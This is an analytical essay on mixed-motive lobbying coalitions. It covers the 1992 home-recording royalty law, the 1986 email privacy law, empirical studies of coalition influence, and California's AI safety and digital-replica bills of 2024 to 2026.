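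The House Judiciary Committee rejected this plan and gave featured artists the right to claim their money directly. It also deleted a section that would have let companies and rights holders set up private systems for collecting and distributing royalties. In the Senate's version, such a system needed the support of two-thirds of each group, measured by sales, so large record companies could have outvoted hundreds of small ones. The House committee thought the official system would better protect individual composers, performers and smaller companies. The enacted law followed the House on both points. It also bars claimants from changing the split among the groups when they negotiate over payments.

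Songwriters did slightly worse in the final wording. The House bill gave them their half "notwithstanding any contractual obligation to the contrary", but the current law omits those words. They are still entitled to half, but it is less clear what happens if a writer has signed that money away.

The text was therefore good for performers, given their weak position. They owed much of this to the House committee, which rewrote the bill between February and July 1992. The private bargain had promised them a percentage but would have left the record companies in control of the money.

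### An exception for computers

Computer makers did not join the bargain, but their trade association warned the Senate committee that the bill's definitions were too broad. The first draft covered almost any object that stored sounds, and many computer programs made sounds. The committee wrote a narrower definition and hoped it would save Congress from revisiting the subject almost every year as technology changed.

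The enacted version covers copies of a "digital musical recording", meaning an object that contains only sounds and incidental material, and excludes objects that contain computer programs. It covers a recorder only if its makers design or market the recording function primarily for copying music. The computer makers had a reasonable case for an exception, since many people who bought a computer in 1992 did not intend to copy music. But the exception became more valuable every year. At $8 each, a million computers would have brought in $8 million, more than the royalty funds collected in 2000.

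In 1998 Diamond Multimedia began selling the Rio, a pocket-sized player for MP3 files, which are compressed digital recordings. The record companies' trade association and the Alliance of Artists and Recording Companies, which collected royalties for musicians and record companies, sued to make Diamond pay the royalty on the Rio and include copy control. A trial judge refused to stop its sale, partly because copy control would have accomplished nothing. The Rio had no digital output, so nobody could make further copies from it.

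The Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled for Diamond in 1999, and Hull explains its reasoning. The Act covered a device only if it could copy a digital musical recording, directly or from a transmission. Rio owners copied their songs from a computer's hard drive, which was not a digital musical recording because it contained programs. The Rio also couldn't record broadcasts. The computer itself was exempt because copying music was not its primary purpose. When the record companies complained that any recording could now escape the Act by passing through a hard drive, the judges replied that "the Act seems to have been expressly designed to create this loophole."

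Because computers were exempt from the Act, they also did not get its protection from lawsuits. The file-sharing service Napster tried to rely on the *Diamond* decision in 2000, but a court rejected this because the decision concerned a statute that did not apply.

### What the funds collected

When Congress passed the Act, the music industry expected digital recorders to replace cassette recorders within about a decade and to bring in about $100 million a year by 2002. The table compares that forecast with actual receipts. The figures through 2000 come from Hull, and the 2001 figure comes from the U.S. Copyright Office's *Financial Statement for Compulsory Licenses*. The last three columns apply the shares set by law to the receipts, before costs and interest.

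| Year | Receipts | Featured artists | Session musicians and singers | Songwriters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | $518,000 | $133,000 | $14,000 | $86,000 |
| 1996 | $371,000 | $95,000 | $10,000 | $62,000 |
| 1998 | $1,450,000 | $371,000 | $39,000 | $242,000 |
| 2000 | $5,426,000 | $1,389,000 | $145,000 | $904,000 |
| 2001 | $3,703,000 | $948,000 | $99,000 | $617,000 |
| Forecast for 2002 | $100,000,000 | $25,600,000 | $2,667,000 | $16,667,000 |

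Receipts from late 1992 through 2000 totaled about $13.2 million. The alliance represented about 900 recording artists. If they alone had split the featured artists' share for 2000 equally, each would have received about $1,500 before costs.

Payments were smaller than receipts and often late. In the first few years, administrative costs used about a quarter of the money. The organizations for publishers and songwriters could not agree how to divide the songs fund, so their royalties for 1995 through 1998 were not paid until 2001. Of the $3.7 million collected for 2001, the Copyright Office had distributed $2.6 million by September 2002 and still held another $1.3 million in securities.

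The main problem was that few Americans bought the recorders. Lawsuits and threats of lawsuits had kept DAT out of most American stores until 1990, and few albums were available on it. Copy control may have put some buyers off, but the machines were also expensive, and people who wanted good sound already had compact discs. Receipts rose in the late 1990s as recorders became cheaper and home CD recorders went on sale. In 2002, Hull thought this could revive the Act and proposed letting officials adjust the royalty rates.

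Higher rates would not have helped for long, because people increasingly copied music with computers and portable players whose makers owed no royalties. The Copyright Royalty Board (2017), the panel that oversees the payments, announced that receipts for 2016 had not covered the cost of running the funds. It stopped accepting filings about how to distribute the money. Performers and record companies had meanwhile sued carmakers over dashboard systems that copied CDs onto a hard drive, but in 2020 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the Act did not cover these systems either.

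The Library of Congress' *Statutory Licensing Fiduciary Assets* (2025) reports that nobody paid royalties under the Act in fiscal 2023 or 2024. The funds held $155,000 at the end of September 2024. In fiscal 2024, the same office received $194 million in royalties from cable and satellite companies for retransmitting television and radio broadcasts, so it could collect such payments when an industry owed them.

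The Act did provide for one kind of review, though it was much weaker than those under the ozone treaty. From the Act's sixth year, rights holders could ask for a higher maximum royalty per recorder if more than a fifth of payments had reached the existing maximum, but the increase could not exceed inflation. By 2000, the royalty on a recorder that sold for $500 was only about $6, so the maximum no longer mattered. Rights holders needed a way to add new devices, which meant going back to Congress.

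### Which creators did the Act serve?

Songwriters got both things they had demanded in 1990, a royalty and a law that covered every type of digital music recorder then coming to market. Featured artists got a payment that their record companies could not withhold to recover an advance. Session musicians and singers got a small share that did not depend on bargaining with a company. But the royalties brought in almost no money, so all these groups gained little from terms that favored them. The record companies fared no better, even with the largest share, and the Act's copy-control system did not cover computers.

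Electronics makers got the most lasting benefit, which was protection from lawsuits. It did not depend on how many digital recorders they sold, and it still applied to analog recorders after the royalty brought in little or no money.

### Guaranteed payments and rights that performers can sell

In 1710, authors received an exclusive right to print their books that applied to every printer and every edition, but a bookseller could buy all of it in one contract. Performers in 1992 had a more secure claim to their money, which went to them directly, but it came from only a few types of machine.

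Record companies probably recover some of the guaranteed payment by offering performers smaller advances. If a company knows that a singer will receive $1,000 from the government fund, it can offer her $1,000 less. But it cannot easily do this to a singer who signed years earlier, and it can take back little from a session guitarist who already works for the union minimum. The guarantee also helps artists whose music sells better than anyone expected when they signed.

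A law can pay performers directly and draw on a broader source of money. In 1995 Congress gave performers and record companies a right to royalties from some digital music services. *Statement of Marybeth Peters*, testimony by the head of the Copyright Office, describes a draft under which featured artists would receive part of the fees. The law now gives 45 percent to featured artists, 5 percent to session musicians and singers, and 50 percent to the owners of the recordings. The nonprofit SoundExchange collects the money from satellite and internet radio and pays performers their share directly. It has distributed roughly $1 billion a year in the 2020s.

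Performers who now seek legal control over digital replicas of their voices, including through the proposed NO FAKES Act, also have to consider whether an employer could make them sign that control away. A law could let them refuse a replica, guarantee them a payment for each use, or both. A right to refuse does little for a new performer if every studio demands permission as a condition of work. A guaranteed payment would help that performer more if the law covered the ways companies used the replica.

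The type of right still affects what artists earn from on-demand streaming. Services such as Spotify, where listeners choose each song, get most of their licenses for recordings from record companies. The 1995 law's guaranteed split does not apply to these licenses, so a featured artist's earnings from a stream depend mainly on the contract with the record company, including any advance not yet repaid.

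## Email privacy in 1986, where civil liberties groups allied with technology companies

The allies who campaigned for an email privacy law in the mid-1980s had less to quarrel about than musicians and record companies, who had to divide the same royalties. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the communications industry both wanted to keep police and hackers out of people's messages. But the industry also held information about its customers and had no reason to seek limits on its own use of it. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 restrained the government much more than it restrained companies.

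### A wiretap law for sounds

Since 1968, federal law had required police to get a court order before tapping a telephone and had made private wiretapping a crime. But the law covered only common carriers, companies such as AT&T that carried calls for the general public, and only "aural" interception, which the Supreme Court took to mean intercepting something a person could overhear. It did not cover email, which makes no sound and was carried by companies that did not count as common carriers. One of the law's drafters later said that Congress had deliberately left out computer data because it was not ready to deal with computer privacy.

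Stored messages had even less protection. Email companies often kept copies for about three months in case their systems failed. In 1976 the Supreme Court had held that a bank customer could not contest the disclosure of his records because they belonged to the bank. Prosecutors thought the same reasoning applied to email. The hearings printed in the House Judiciary Committee's *Electronic Communications Privacy Act* (1986) describe a test of this theory in 1983, when a federal prosecutor subpoenaed everything that The Source, an early online service, held on certain customers, including their messages. The company handed over billing and subscriber data but resisted turning over the rest. The government eventually gave up, so no court settled the question.

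Email companies took in about $250 million a year and expected that to grow to $2 billion to $3 billion by the early 1990s if customers trusted them. Philip Walker, a lawyer for the email company GTE Telenet, considered hackers the most immediate threat. If a hacker broke into computers in another state, that state could do little about it, and his own state had little reason to prosecute him. The companies also wanted clear rules for answering government requests.

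The ACLU worried mostly about government surveillance, but in 1984 it warned that businesses as well as government agencies were building databases of personal information that they could easily share and merge.

### Winning over the Justice Department

The alliance took shape at two meetings that the ACLU helped organize in Washington in June 1984 and January 1985. AT&T, Citibank, The Source and the credit-reporting company TRW sent people to the first meeting, as did the congressional committees that would write the bill. The companies had far more money and were, by most measures, better organized. But the ACLU had more influence over the text than its budget would suggest, because it had helped bring the group together and had commented on early drafts.

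Robert Kastenmeier, the Wisconsin Democrat who led the effort in the House, had held hearings on wiretap reform as early as 1978, without getting a new law. In May 1985 the Justice Department told him that the existing law had no serious flaws and that Congress should leave it alone for now. Business support improved his prospects. In April 1986 the National Association of Manufacturers asked Attorney General Edwin Meese to personally help resolve the remaining disputes. On June 6 the department wrote that it "strongly supports" the bill, which Kastenmeier's subcommittee had by then "substantially modified to accommodate our concerns."

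Addressing the Justice Department's concerns required substantial concessions. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986* (1986), the department could tap telephones for a longer list of crimes, and more officials could apply for the orders. It could also follow a suspect who kept changing telephones, and warning the target of a wiretap became a crime. The ACLU had wanted a warrant requirement for video surveillance, but the final law left it out. The ACLU did get a court-order requirement for pen registers, devices that record the numbers a telephone dials, but judges had to grant the order whenever a prosecutor certified that the information was relevant.

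The House passed the bill on June 23, and it became law on October 21, according to IP Mall's *Consolidated Legislative Intellectual Property (CLIP) 1969-1988*.

### Four kinds of information

The Act set different rules for messages in transit, stored messages and customer records. A search warrant requires a judge or magistrate to find probable cause, while investigators can usually issue a subpoena without a judge's approval.

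| Information | What the government needed | What an email company serving the public could give private parties |
|---|---|---|
| Messages in transit | A court order based on probable cause | Nothing without consent, with narrow exceptions |
| Messages stored for 180 days or less | A search warrant | Nothing without consent, with narrow exceptions |
| Messages stored for more than 180 days | A warrant, or a subpoena or weaker court order with notice to the customer | Nothing without consent, with narrow exceptions |
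| Customer records | A subpoena, court order or warrant, or the customer's consent | Anything |

A message that arrived on New Year's Day was therefore safe from a subpoena in June but not in July. Investigators who used a subpoena had to notify the customer, though they could often delay the notice. A 2013 committee report posted by the Federation of American Scientists explains that the law presumed a customer had abandoned any message left for about six months. That presumption was reasonable when companies normally deleted their copies after three months, but not once people kept years of correspondence online.

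The Justice Department also argued for years that a message lost the warrant protection as soon as its recipient opened it, however new it was. This was close to the department's March 1986 proposal that a subpoena should be enough to obtain messages a company kept on file after delivery.

The Act was weak on enforcement. It let people sue over violations, but it had no rule keeping illegally obtained messages out of court, a gap Calabrese (2015) described to the House Judiciary Committee for the Center for Democracy and Technology. The Justice Department had strongly opposed such a rule. *House Report 106-932* describes a later bill that would have added one and required yearly reports on how often the government demanded stored messages. That bill never became law, so it is hard to measure how much the 1986 Act reduced surveillance.

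The Act gave cellular telephone companies a cheap form of security by making it a crime to listen to calls. Tandy, which sold both cellular phones and radio scanners, estimated that Americans owned about 200,000 of the phones and 4 to 5 million scanners, most of which a hobbyist could modify to pick up the calls. Tandy's representative thought reliable encryption would cost $3,000 or $4,000 per phone. The Justice Department warned that it would win few cases against eavesdroppers, and Dynascan, a maker of cordless phones, complained that the law would make callers feel safer than they were.

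### Anyone except the government

The last row of the table shows the Act's largest gap. An email company could not give a customer's messages to an advertiser, but it could give or sell the advertiser the customer's name, address and payment history, which a detective needed a subpoena to get. The Senate report mentions this permission in a single sentence, saying that a provider may divulge "customer lists and payments to anyone except a Government agency."

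In 1986 this permission was in section 2703 of the criminal code, which deals with government demands. In 2001 Congress moved it to section 2702, which covers voluntary disclosure by providers. That section still bans providers from disclosing contents, with exceptions, and lets them give other customer records to anyone "other than a governmental entity". Those records have become much more revealing. The Congressional Research Service's *Stored Communications Act* notes that information other than contents can include the websites a person visits and the sender, recipient and time of each email.

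The Act was lenient toward companies in other ways. Its ban on disclosing messages applied only to services offered to the public, so it did not cover an employer's internal email system. The Act also let the operator of an email system look at the messages stored on it. In 2003 a federal appeals court used this exception to reject a claim against the insurance company Nationwide, which had searched an agent's email on its own server.

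Consumers Union, the publisher of *Consumer Reports*, had asked Congress to hold email companies liable if reckless security exposed people's messages. The Senate report rejected this, explaining that only a company that "knowingly" disclosed messages would break the law. Consumers Union did get an assurance that the Act would not weaken existing limits on disclosing credit reports.

The bill's supporters included the Direct Marketing Association, the Associated Credit Bureaus, TRW and Equifax, all of which dealt in personal information or represented companies that did. They had reasons to want the law apart from the exception. One credit company, for example, wrote that its industry needed protection from computer crime. Companies may never have had to fight for the exception, or trade their support for it, because the bill did not threaten their use of customer records.

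### Digital Due Process

The 180-day rule survived after both of its original backers had turned against it, so Yandle's explanation that such laws last because both groups defend them does not fit it. In March 2010 the ACLU announced that it had joined AT&T, Google, Microsoft, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and others in a coalition called Digital Due Process. The coalition's main demand was that the government get a warrant for private messages and files of any age.

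Datamation, a trade publication, described the members as "often-feuding" groups and businesses that found it easier to agree about government surveillance. The coalition's proposals covered only government access. In a release carried by Common Dreams (2010), the ACLU called the proposals critical first steps and asked Congress to go further.

The coalition's main demand became the Email Privacy Act, which the House passed 419 to 0 in April 2016. The Association of Research Libraries was pleased that the bill had no exception for civil agencies. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which cannot apply for criminal search warrants, had wanted a way to get messages from email companies without a warrant.

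In the Senate, opponents stopped the bill without having to vote against it. John Cornyn of Texas proposed an amendment that would have let the FBI demand records of people's internet activity without a judge's approval. The bill's Senate sponsors, Patrick Leahy and Mike Lee, withdrew it from committee rather than risk passing it with such additions. The House passed the bill again in 2017, but the Senate again did not pass it.

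In 1986 the alliance accepted wider surveillance powers in exchange for a privacy law. It was able to refuse such a trade in 2016 because a court had already given it most of what the bill offered.

### Warshak and Carpenter

Steven Warshak ran a company in Ohio that sold a "male enhancement" pill. While investigating him for fraud, the government obtained about 27,000 of his emails from his internet provider without a warrant, using a subpoena and a court order under the 1986 Act. In December 2010 the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit held that this violated the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches and seizures. The judges reasoned that people expect their email to be private, just as they do their letters and telephone calls. They held the Act unconstitutional to the extent that it allowed the government to get email without a warrant.

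Warshak did not benefit much. The court let prosecutors use the emails because the agents had relied on the Act in good faith. But the large email companies began to insist on warrants nationwide, and the Justice Department made it a policy to get them.

The Supreme Court extended similar protection to some customer records in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). The FBI had used an order under the Act to get 127 days of cellphone location records for Timothy Carpenter, a suspect in a series of store robberies. The Court ruled, five to four, that the government generally needs a warrant for such records. It called the decision narrow and did not overturn the 1976 ruling on bank records. Carpenter's conviction stood, again because the agents had relied on the Act in good faith.

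These decisions filled much of the gap that the Email Privacy Act would have closed, but the Fourth Amendment does not restrict private companies, so courts could not use it to stop an email provider from selling customer records. The Email Privacy Act would not have stopped such sales either. Its text in the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Report 114-528* revises parts of section 2702 but keeps the provision that lets providers give records to private parties.

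That permission also weakens the limits on the government. An internet provider cannot sell its customers' records directly to the police, but it can sell them to a data broker, and the Act does not stop the broker from selling them to the police. In April 2024 the House voted 219 to 199 for the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have ended such purchases, but the Senate did not take it up before that Congress ended. Counsel Stack's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, a copy of the statute that includes amendments from the Congress elected in 2024, still contains the 180-day rule.

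### Could the ACLU have asked for more?

One defense of the privacy groups, supported by good evidence, is that they knew what they were accepting and that commercial data collection was then a minor problem. Jerry Berman, the ACLU's chief negotiator, wrote in June 1985 that weakening one provision on video surveillance was unfortunate but necessary to reduce the administration's opposition. At the January 1985 meeting, Walker said that most email companies had not yet faced extensive commercial uses of subscriber information. If the bill had restricted those uses, the ACLU might have lost the business support that helped persuade the Justice Department. The ACLU might then have had no statute at all, 24 years before *Warshak* was decided.

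But Berman had seen the problem, and at the same meeting he suggested borrowing from the Cable Act of 1984, which generally barred cable companies from disclosing subscribers' personal information without notice and consent. In June 1985 he also asked for a right to sue email companies that disclosed records without authorization. The ACLU's letter of support in March 1986 did not repeat either request. The ACLU's priority was restricting the government, and its allies agreed with it on that.

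The email companies wanted customers to trust them, so they supported limits on hackers and the police. Limits on their own business would have cost them money, and nobody in the alliance with comparable resources was pressing for those. In this way, an ally's interests can restrict what a rule covers without the ally having to threaten to leave.

But the limit was not fixed. Cable companies had accepted privacy rules in a law that also freed most of them from local price controls, which suggests that an industry will accept restrictions in a bill it badly wants. In 1988, after a newspaper obtained a list of videos rented by Supreme Court nominee Robert Bork, Congress banned video stores from disclosing what individual customers watched. The law still let stores give marketers their customers' names and addresses, and the types of films they rented, unless the customers objected.

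## What studies of many lobbying coalitions find

The coalitions behind the match tax and the scrubber rule are famous partly because they won, and historians have less reason to write about coalitions that failed. Political scientists have tried to correct for this by comparing the results of hundreds or thousands of coalitions, including the failures.

*Power to the Partner* (Dwidar 2022), a draft chapter for a book on advocacy coalitions, lists four studies from 1993 to 2006 that found either no link or a negative link between forming a coalition and getting one's way. Five studies from 2007 to 2019 found a positive link. Groups are more likely to look for allies when their opponents are strong, so coalitions take on harder fights than groups that lobby alone and can look weak in a simple comparison. This may explain part of the disagreement between the studies.

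### Which bills advance

Geoff Lorenz, a political scientist at the University of Nebraska, studied more than 4,700 bills introduced in Congress between 2005 and 2014. He explains in LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress* that he counted a bill as successful if a committee took it up, because most bills die before that. A coalition was diverse if its members came from many industries, causes and other interests. Support from a diverse coalition substantially improved a bill's chances. Large coalitions tended to do worse than small ones, other things equal, and campaign contributions made no detectable difference.

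Lorenz thinks committee chairs treat diverse support as a sign that a bill can survive later votes. But diverse groups may also support a bill because it already looks likely to pass. His data on groups' positions came from a nonprofit that covered only about a fifth of bills and was more likely to cover prominent ones.

In *When Diversity Works*, Junk (2019) compared 122 lobbying coalitions on 50 issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. She measured diversity by the types of interests in a coalition, such as business associations and nongovernmental organizations, and success by whether the coalition attained its policy preferences. Diverse coalitions did significantly better than uniform ones on issues that attracted a lot of lobbying, but worse on issues that attracted little. Junk suggests that working with unlike partners is difficult, and that heavy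 lobbying gives them a reason to accept the difficulty and makes politicians more nervous about acting without broad support. With only 122 coalitions spread over 50 issues, it is hard to rule out that some succeeded because they asked for things that were easier to get.

The summaries that Lorenz and Junk wrote for general readers give the direction of these effects but not their size. Data published in 2026 on 33,176 California bills from 1997 to 2018 make an estimate possible. Legislative staff there list the organizations that write in for or against each bill. With each organization assigned to one of 14 types, such as business or labor, the diversity of a bill's supporters is

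D = 1 − (s₁² + s₂² + … + s₁₄²)

where each *s* is one type's share of the supporters. Ten companies score 0, while five companies and five unions score 1 − (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5.

Other things equal, a one-point increase in *D* was associated with 20 to 25 percent higher odds that a bill would pass both houses, so an increase of 0.5 corresponds to 10 to 12 percent higher odds. For example, if a bill backed by ten companies has a 60 percent chance of passing, the same bill backed by five companies and five unions would have a 62 or 63 percent chance. Each additional supporter was associated with 1 to 3 percent higher odds, but coalitions that were both very large and very diverse gained less than these two effects would suggest.

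Diversity may not cause even these small effects, since groups may join forces because a bill is controversial. In these figures, a coalition is everyone on the same side of a bill, whether or not they ever spoke to each other. Past cooperation seems to matter. Bills backed by racial minority groups benefited less than others from support that was both large and diverse, but this disadvantage largely disappeared when the supporters had often been on the same side before.

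Robin Phinney's 2017 book *Strange Bedfellows* focuses on the 1996 federal welfare reform. Phinney argues that groups representing poor people make up for their lack of resources by lobbying with groups unlike themselves. The partners can pool their resources and show politicians that support is broad.

One alliance of that period opposed the "family cap", which denied extra benefits to mothers who had another child while on welfare. Feminist groups thought it punished poor women, while Catholic bishops and the National Right to Life Committee feared it would lead to more abortions. Congress let each state decide, and more than 20 adopted a cap. The same reform ended the federal guarantee of cash aid, which many advocates for the poor had wanted to keep. We can't tell from one reform how often such alliances work.

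### Comments on agency rules

Federal agencies usually have to publish a draft rule and consider public comments before finalizing it. Since the comments and the final rule are public, researchers can compare what coalitions asked for with what they got.

David Nelson and Susan Webb Yackee found in 2012 that coalitions had more influence when they were larger, agreed on a message and could supply technical information. Their work is mainly about consensus rather than diversity, and a united message may conceal demands that some members gave up to reach agreement.

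Consensus may also exist only among companies. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, examined more than 1,500 rules that the White House budget office had reviewed. Lobbying during the review was associated with changes to the rules. Changes were more likely when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did. But a change in the text doesn't show that the lobbyists liked the new version.

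In *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, Dwidar (2021) tested more directly whether diverse coalitions have more influence, using nearly 350 rules proposed between 2005 and 2015. She treated organizations that signed the same comment as a coalition and called it organizationally diverse if it mixed different kinds of groups, such as unions and advocacy groups. She used plagiarism-detection software to find phrases that the comment shared with the final rule. Comments from organizationally diverse coalitions shared more language with the final rules, but comments from bipartisan or business-dominated coalitions did not.

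In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* (2019), Dwidar called the effects "really striking" but gave no figures. She had worried that comments might match the final rule only because both repeated the draft rule. She rescored about 225 comments after removing their quotations from the draft, and the new scores correlated with the old ones at about 0.92. But an agency can still copy a coalition's definitions while rejecting its main demand.

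A greater weakness for understanding mixed-motive coalitions is that businesses and very wealthy groups rarely joined the diverse coalitions in Dwidar's data, so her results provide little evidence about alliances like the one between the Sierra Club and the eastern coal producers. She also found that coalitions in general had more influence on rules that attracted less attention. This need not contradict Junk's result, which comes from comparing diverse coalitions with uniform ones.

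In *Policy Influence*, Judge-Lord took a random sample of rules and judged by hand whether each coalition got the outcome it wanted. Coalitions did better when they brought more members of Congress into the process, but those members sided disproportionately with business-led coalitions. Judge-Lord found little evidence that campaigns to generate thousands of public comments helped directly. Such campaigns may still be useful, because groups decide whether to run one partly by guessing how they would do without it.

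Research on AI rules has not yet addressed influence. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) counted the sources cited in each of 2,664 substantive comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Civil society groups cited 2.3 times as many sources as companies did in comments of the same length, and trade associations and coalitions cited 1.7 times as many. The study did not test whether agencies adopted anything the commenters asked for. It also put trade associations and coalitions in one category, so it cannot show whether an alliance such as a union and a safety group did better than either would have alone.

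Agencies' references to comments would be a poor substitute for such a test. Tran and colleagues describe Love's analysis of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. About two-thirds of the times agencies cited a comment, they made no change to the binding text. They often cited comments to reject them, which Love thinks helps agencies defend their rules in court.

### When a coalition wins and a member doesn't

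Most of these studies measure whether a coalition won, or whether the bill it supported advanced. Judge-Lord argues that the coalition is the right unit to study because a lawyer's technical comment and a mass petition can be parts of the same effort. This approach makes sense for measuring a petition's effect, but it gives every member the same score.

In 2019 California passed AB 392, a law restricting when police may use deadly force. More than 200 organizations of eight types supported it, including clergy, unions, business groups and racial minority groups. In a statistical study, the law counts as a success for a large, diverse coalition. But the legislature had weakened the bill to end the main police groups' opposition, and Black Lives Matter, an early supporter, withdrew over the changes.

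The two kinds of success can differ widely. In an invented example, a nurses' union and a patient-safety group comment together on a draft rule for machines that monitor hospital patients.

| Demand | Who wanted it beforehand | In the joint comment? | In the final rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum number of nurses per ward | Union | Yes | Yes |
| Paid retraining | Union | Yes | Yes |
| Reliable alarms | Both | Yes | Yes |
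| Independent testing | Safety group | Yes | No |
| Public reports of failures | Safety group | No | No |

The coalition got three of the four things it asked for. The union got all three of its original demands, while the safety group got one of three. A researcher who started from the joint comment would miss the demand for public reports, because the safety group had dropped it before the two groups wrote to the agency. Similarly, a researcher studying the email privacy law of 1986 who started from the ACLU's letter supporting the bill would miss requests the ACLU had made the year before but left out of the letter.

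Simple counts can also mislead. If reliable alarms mattered more to the safety group than everything else combined, it may have been quite satisfied with the rule.

### Evidence about the weaker members

The political scientist Dara Strolovitch studied a similar problem inside advocacy groups. For *Affirmative Advocacy* (2007), she surveyed 286 national organizations representing women, racial minorities and low-income people, and interviewed officials at some of them. She asked how active they were on issues affecting different parts of their membership. For a women's organization, affirmative action in higher education mainly affected relatively advantaged women, while welfare mainly affected disadvantaged women. Organizations were considerably more active on issues affecting advantaged subgroups, even when those issues affected fewer people.

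The survey measured what organizations worked on, not what they won, but it suggests that a group can drop its weaker members' demands before it starts working with allies. Dwidar attributes this to money, because these organizations depend on donors and dues-paying members who tend to see work on those demands as narrow or controversial.

Strolovitch's survey also shows why such groups often need better-equipped partners. According to figures Dwidar cites, fewer than 30 percent of these organizations had legal staff and 25 percent employed lobbyists, compared with 50 and 54 percent of mainstream interest groups, respectively. Olson's account of organization would predict this kind of difference.

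Coalitions may give neglected members more of a voice. *Coalitional Lobbying and Intersectional Representation in American Rulemaking* (Dwidar 2021) looked at comments from groups representing women, people of color, Native nations and the poor. The groups were more likely to speak up for people with several overlapping disadvantages when they signed comments with others. This advocacy had more influence when the coalition was organizationally diverse and had more money, but working together did not by itself make it influential.

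Dwidar's dissertation, *Power to the partner*, drew on comments from more than 12,000 organizations between 2004 and 2015. Lobbying in coalitions significantly increased the influence of mainstream groups, but not of groups representing minorities. Those groups gained influence when more of their partners were elite organizations.

The result may mean that a less organized partner needs an organized one to be heard. It could also mean that the agency adopted the elite partner's paragraphs and ignored the rest, since the software cannot identify who contributed a passage the agency copied from a joint comment.

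Another article by Junk, *Co-operation as currency*, came closer to measuring results for individual coalition members. It used a survey of lobbying on 50 issues in five European countries. Groups that actively cooperated reported more influence, and the benefit depended on how much money and other resources they had contributed. But groups may misjudge their influence, and may have reasons to exaggerate it to their own members.

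### What it would take to find out

There is decent evidence that diverse coalitions sometimes do better than uniform ones, but almost no systematic evidence about how the partners divide the gains. None of these studies recorded what each member of a coalition wanted before joining and then looked for those demands in the final text.

Researchers could measure this with records that often already exist. They would list each group's demands in order of importance, using its statements from before the alliance, such as testimony, newsletters and comments it filed alone. They would then follow each demand through the joint comment, the drafts and the final rule. The people judging whether a rule met a demand should not know who had made it. Researchers should separately count demands already in the agency's first draft, since the coalition may not have influenced their inclusion.

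Researchers could start with comments on AI rules, because many organizations comment on several proposals. If a group asks for independent testing whenever it writes alone but omits that demand when it writes with a particular ally, the alliance may be the reason. Researchers could check this against similar groups that commented on the same proposals without allies. If those groups also dropped the demand, the cause was probably something else.

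Tracking the final text would cover only the first of the three tests. Even complete records would not show the demands that a group never wrote down because it knew its allies would refuse them.

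## California's AI bills from 2024 to 2026, where performers' unions backed safety advocates

California's lists of each bill's supporters and opponents also help compare what each member of an AI coalition wanted with what it got. In 2024, AI safety advocates wanted SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophes involving frontier AI. The performers' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed SB 1047 and also wanted two bills on digital replicas. Governor Gavin Newsom signed both replica bills but vetoed SB 1047. The next year, he signed a weaker bill from the safety advocates and vetoed one from the state's labor federation.

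### The three bills of 2024

Actors feared that a studio would scan them once and then use the copy instead of hiring them again. In their 2023 strike, they got the major studios to promise to obtain a performer's informed consent before making a digital replica, and to pay for using it. AB 2602 extended some of this protection to performers not covered by the union's contracts. Under the bill, a company cannot enforce a contract clause if it lets a replica do work the performer would otherwise have done in person, it does not reasonably describe the intended uses, and the performer had no lawyer or union when signing. A performer with a lawyer can still agree to a clause that leaves the uses vague.

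AB 1836 required anyone who used a dead performer's digital replica in a film or sound recording to get permission from the estate, with exceptions for uses such as news and satire.

SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, had no provisions about performers. It applied to AI models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to adopt a safety plan and be able to shut the model down completely. The bill would also have required yearly outside audits and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties.

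### A letter after the vote

SAG-AFTRA took no part in the debate while SB 1047 was before the legislature. The Assembly passed the bill on August 28, by 41 votes to 9 according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. The union wrote to Governor Newsom on September 9, after both houses had passed the bill, so its support could have influenced his decision but not any legislator's vote.

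The letter described the bill's safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons, but the harms it cited from members' own experience were deepfake pornography and stolen likenesses, which SB 1047 did not address. According to The Verge's *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom* (2024), two women's groups also wrote to the governor. The president of one, the National Organization for Women, saw the bill as part of a wider effort to hold large technology companies accountable.

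It is hard to say which side was the organized partner. The safety groups had sponsored SB 1047 and knew its text best. SAG-AFTRA had 160,000 members, some of them world-famous, and a much clearer stake in its own two bills.

Newsom signed those two bills on September 17 at the union's headquarters in Los Angeles. He said they would let the industry keep thriving while strengthening protections for workers. That same week he suggested in an interview that SB 1047 might hurt the state's competitiveness, and he vetoed the bill on September 29.

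This sequence is only weak evidence of a side offer, in which the governor satisfied the union so that it would not fight for SB 1047. The union's bills hardly needed a bargain, since a Senate committee had approved AB 1836 by 11 to 0 in July, as SAG-AFTRA announced, and the full Senate had passed AB 2602 by 37 to 1. A week after the signing, more than 120 actors, directors and other entertainment figures also published a letter asking Newsom to sign SB 1047.

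### Newsom's stated reasons

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether a company used its model in a high-risk setting. He agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, but he wanted rules based on evidence. He contrasted SB 1047 with more than a dozen bills he had just signed on "specific, known risks".

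The first objection does not explain why he signed SB 53 exactly one year later, since that bill uses the same computing threshold and applies most of its duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The California Chamber of Commerce and two other business groups made the same objection to SB 53, that it ignored small companies with dangerous models. The larger change was that SB 53 required much less of the companies it covered.

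### What SB 53 dropped

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts how to regulate frontier AI. One of its three leaders, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had publicly opposed SB 1047. In June 2025 the group recommended that companies disclose more about their risks and that outsiders be able to check those disclosures. On July 9 Wiener rewrote and broadened SB 53 to follow that advice.

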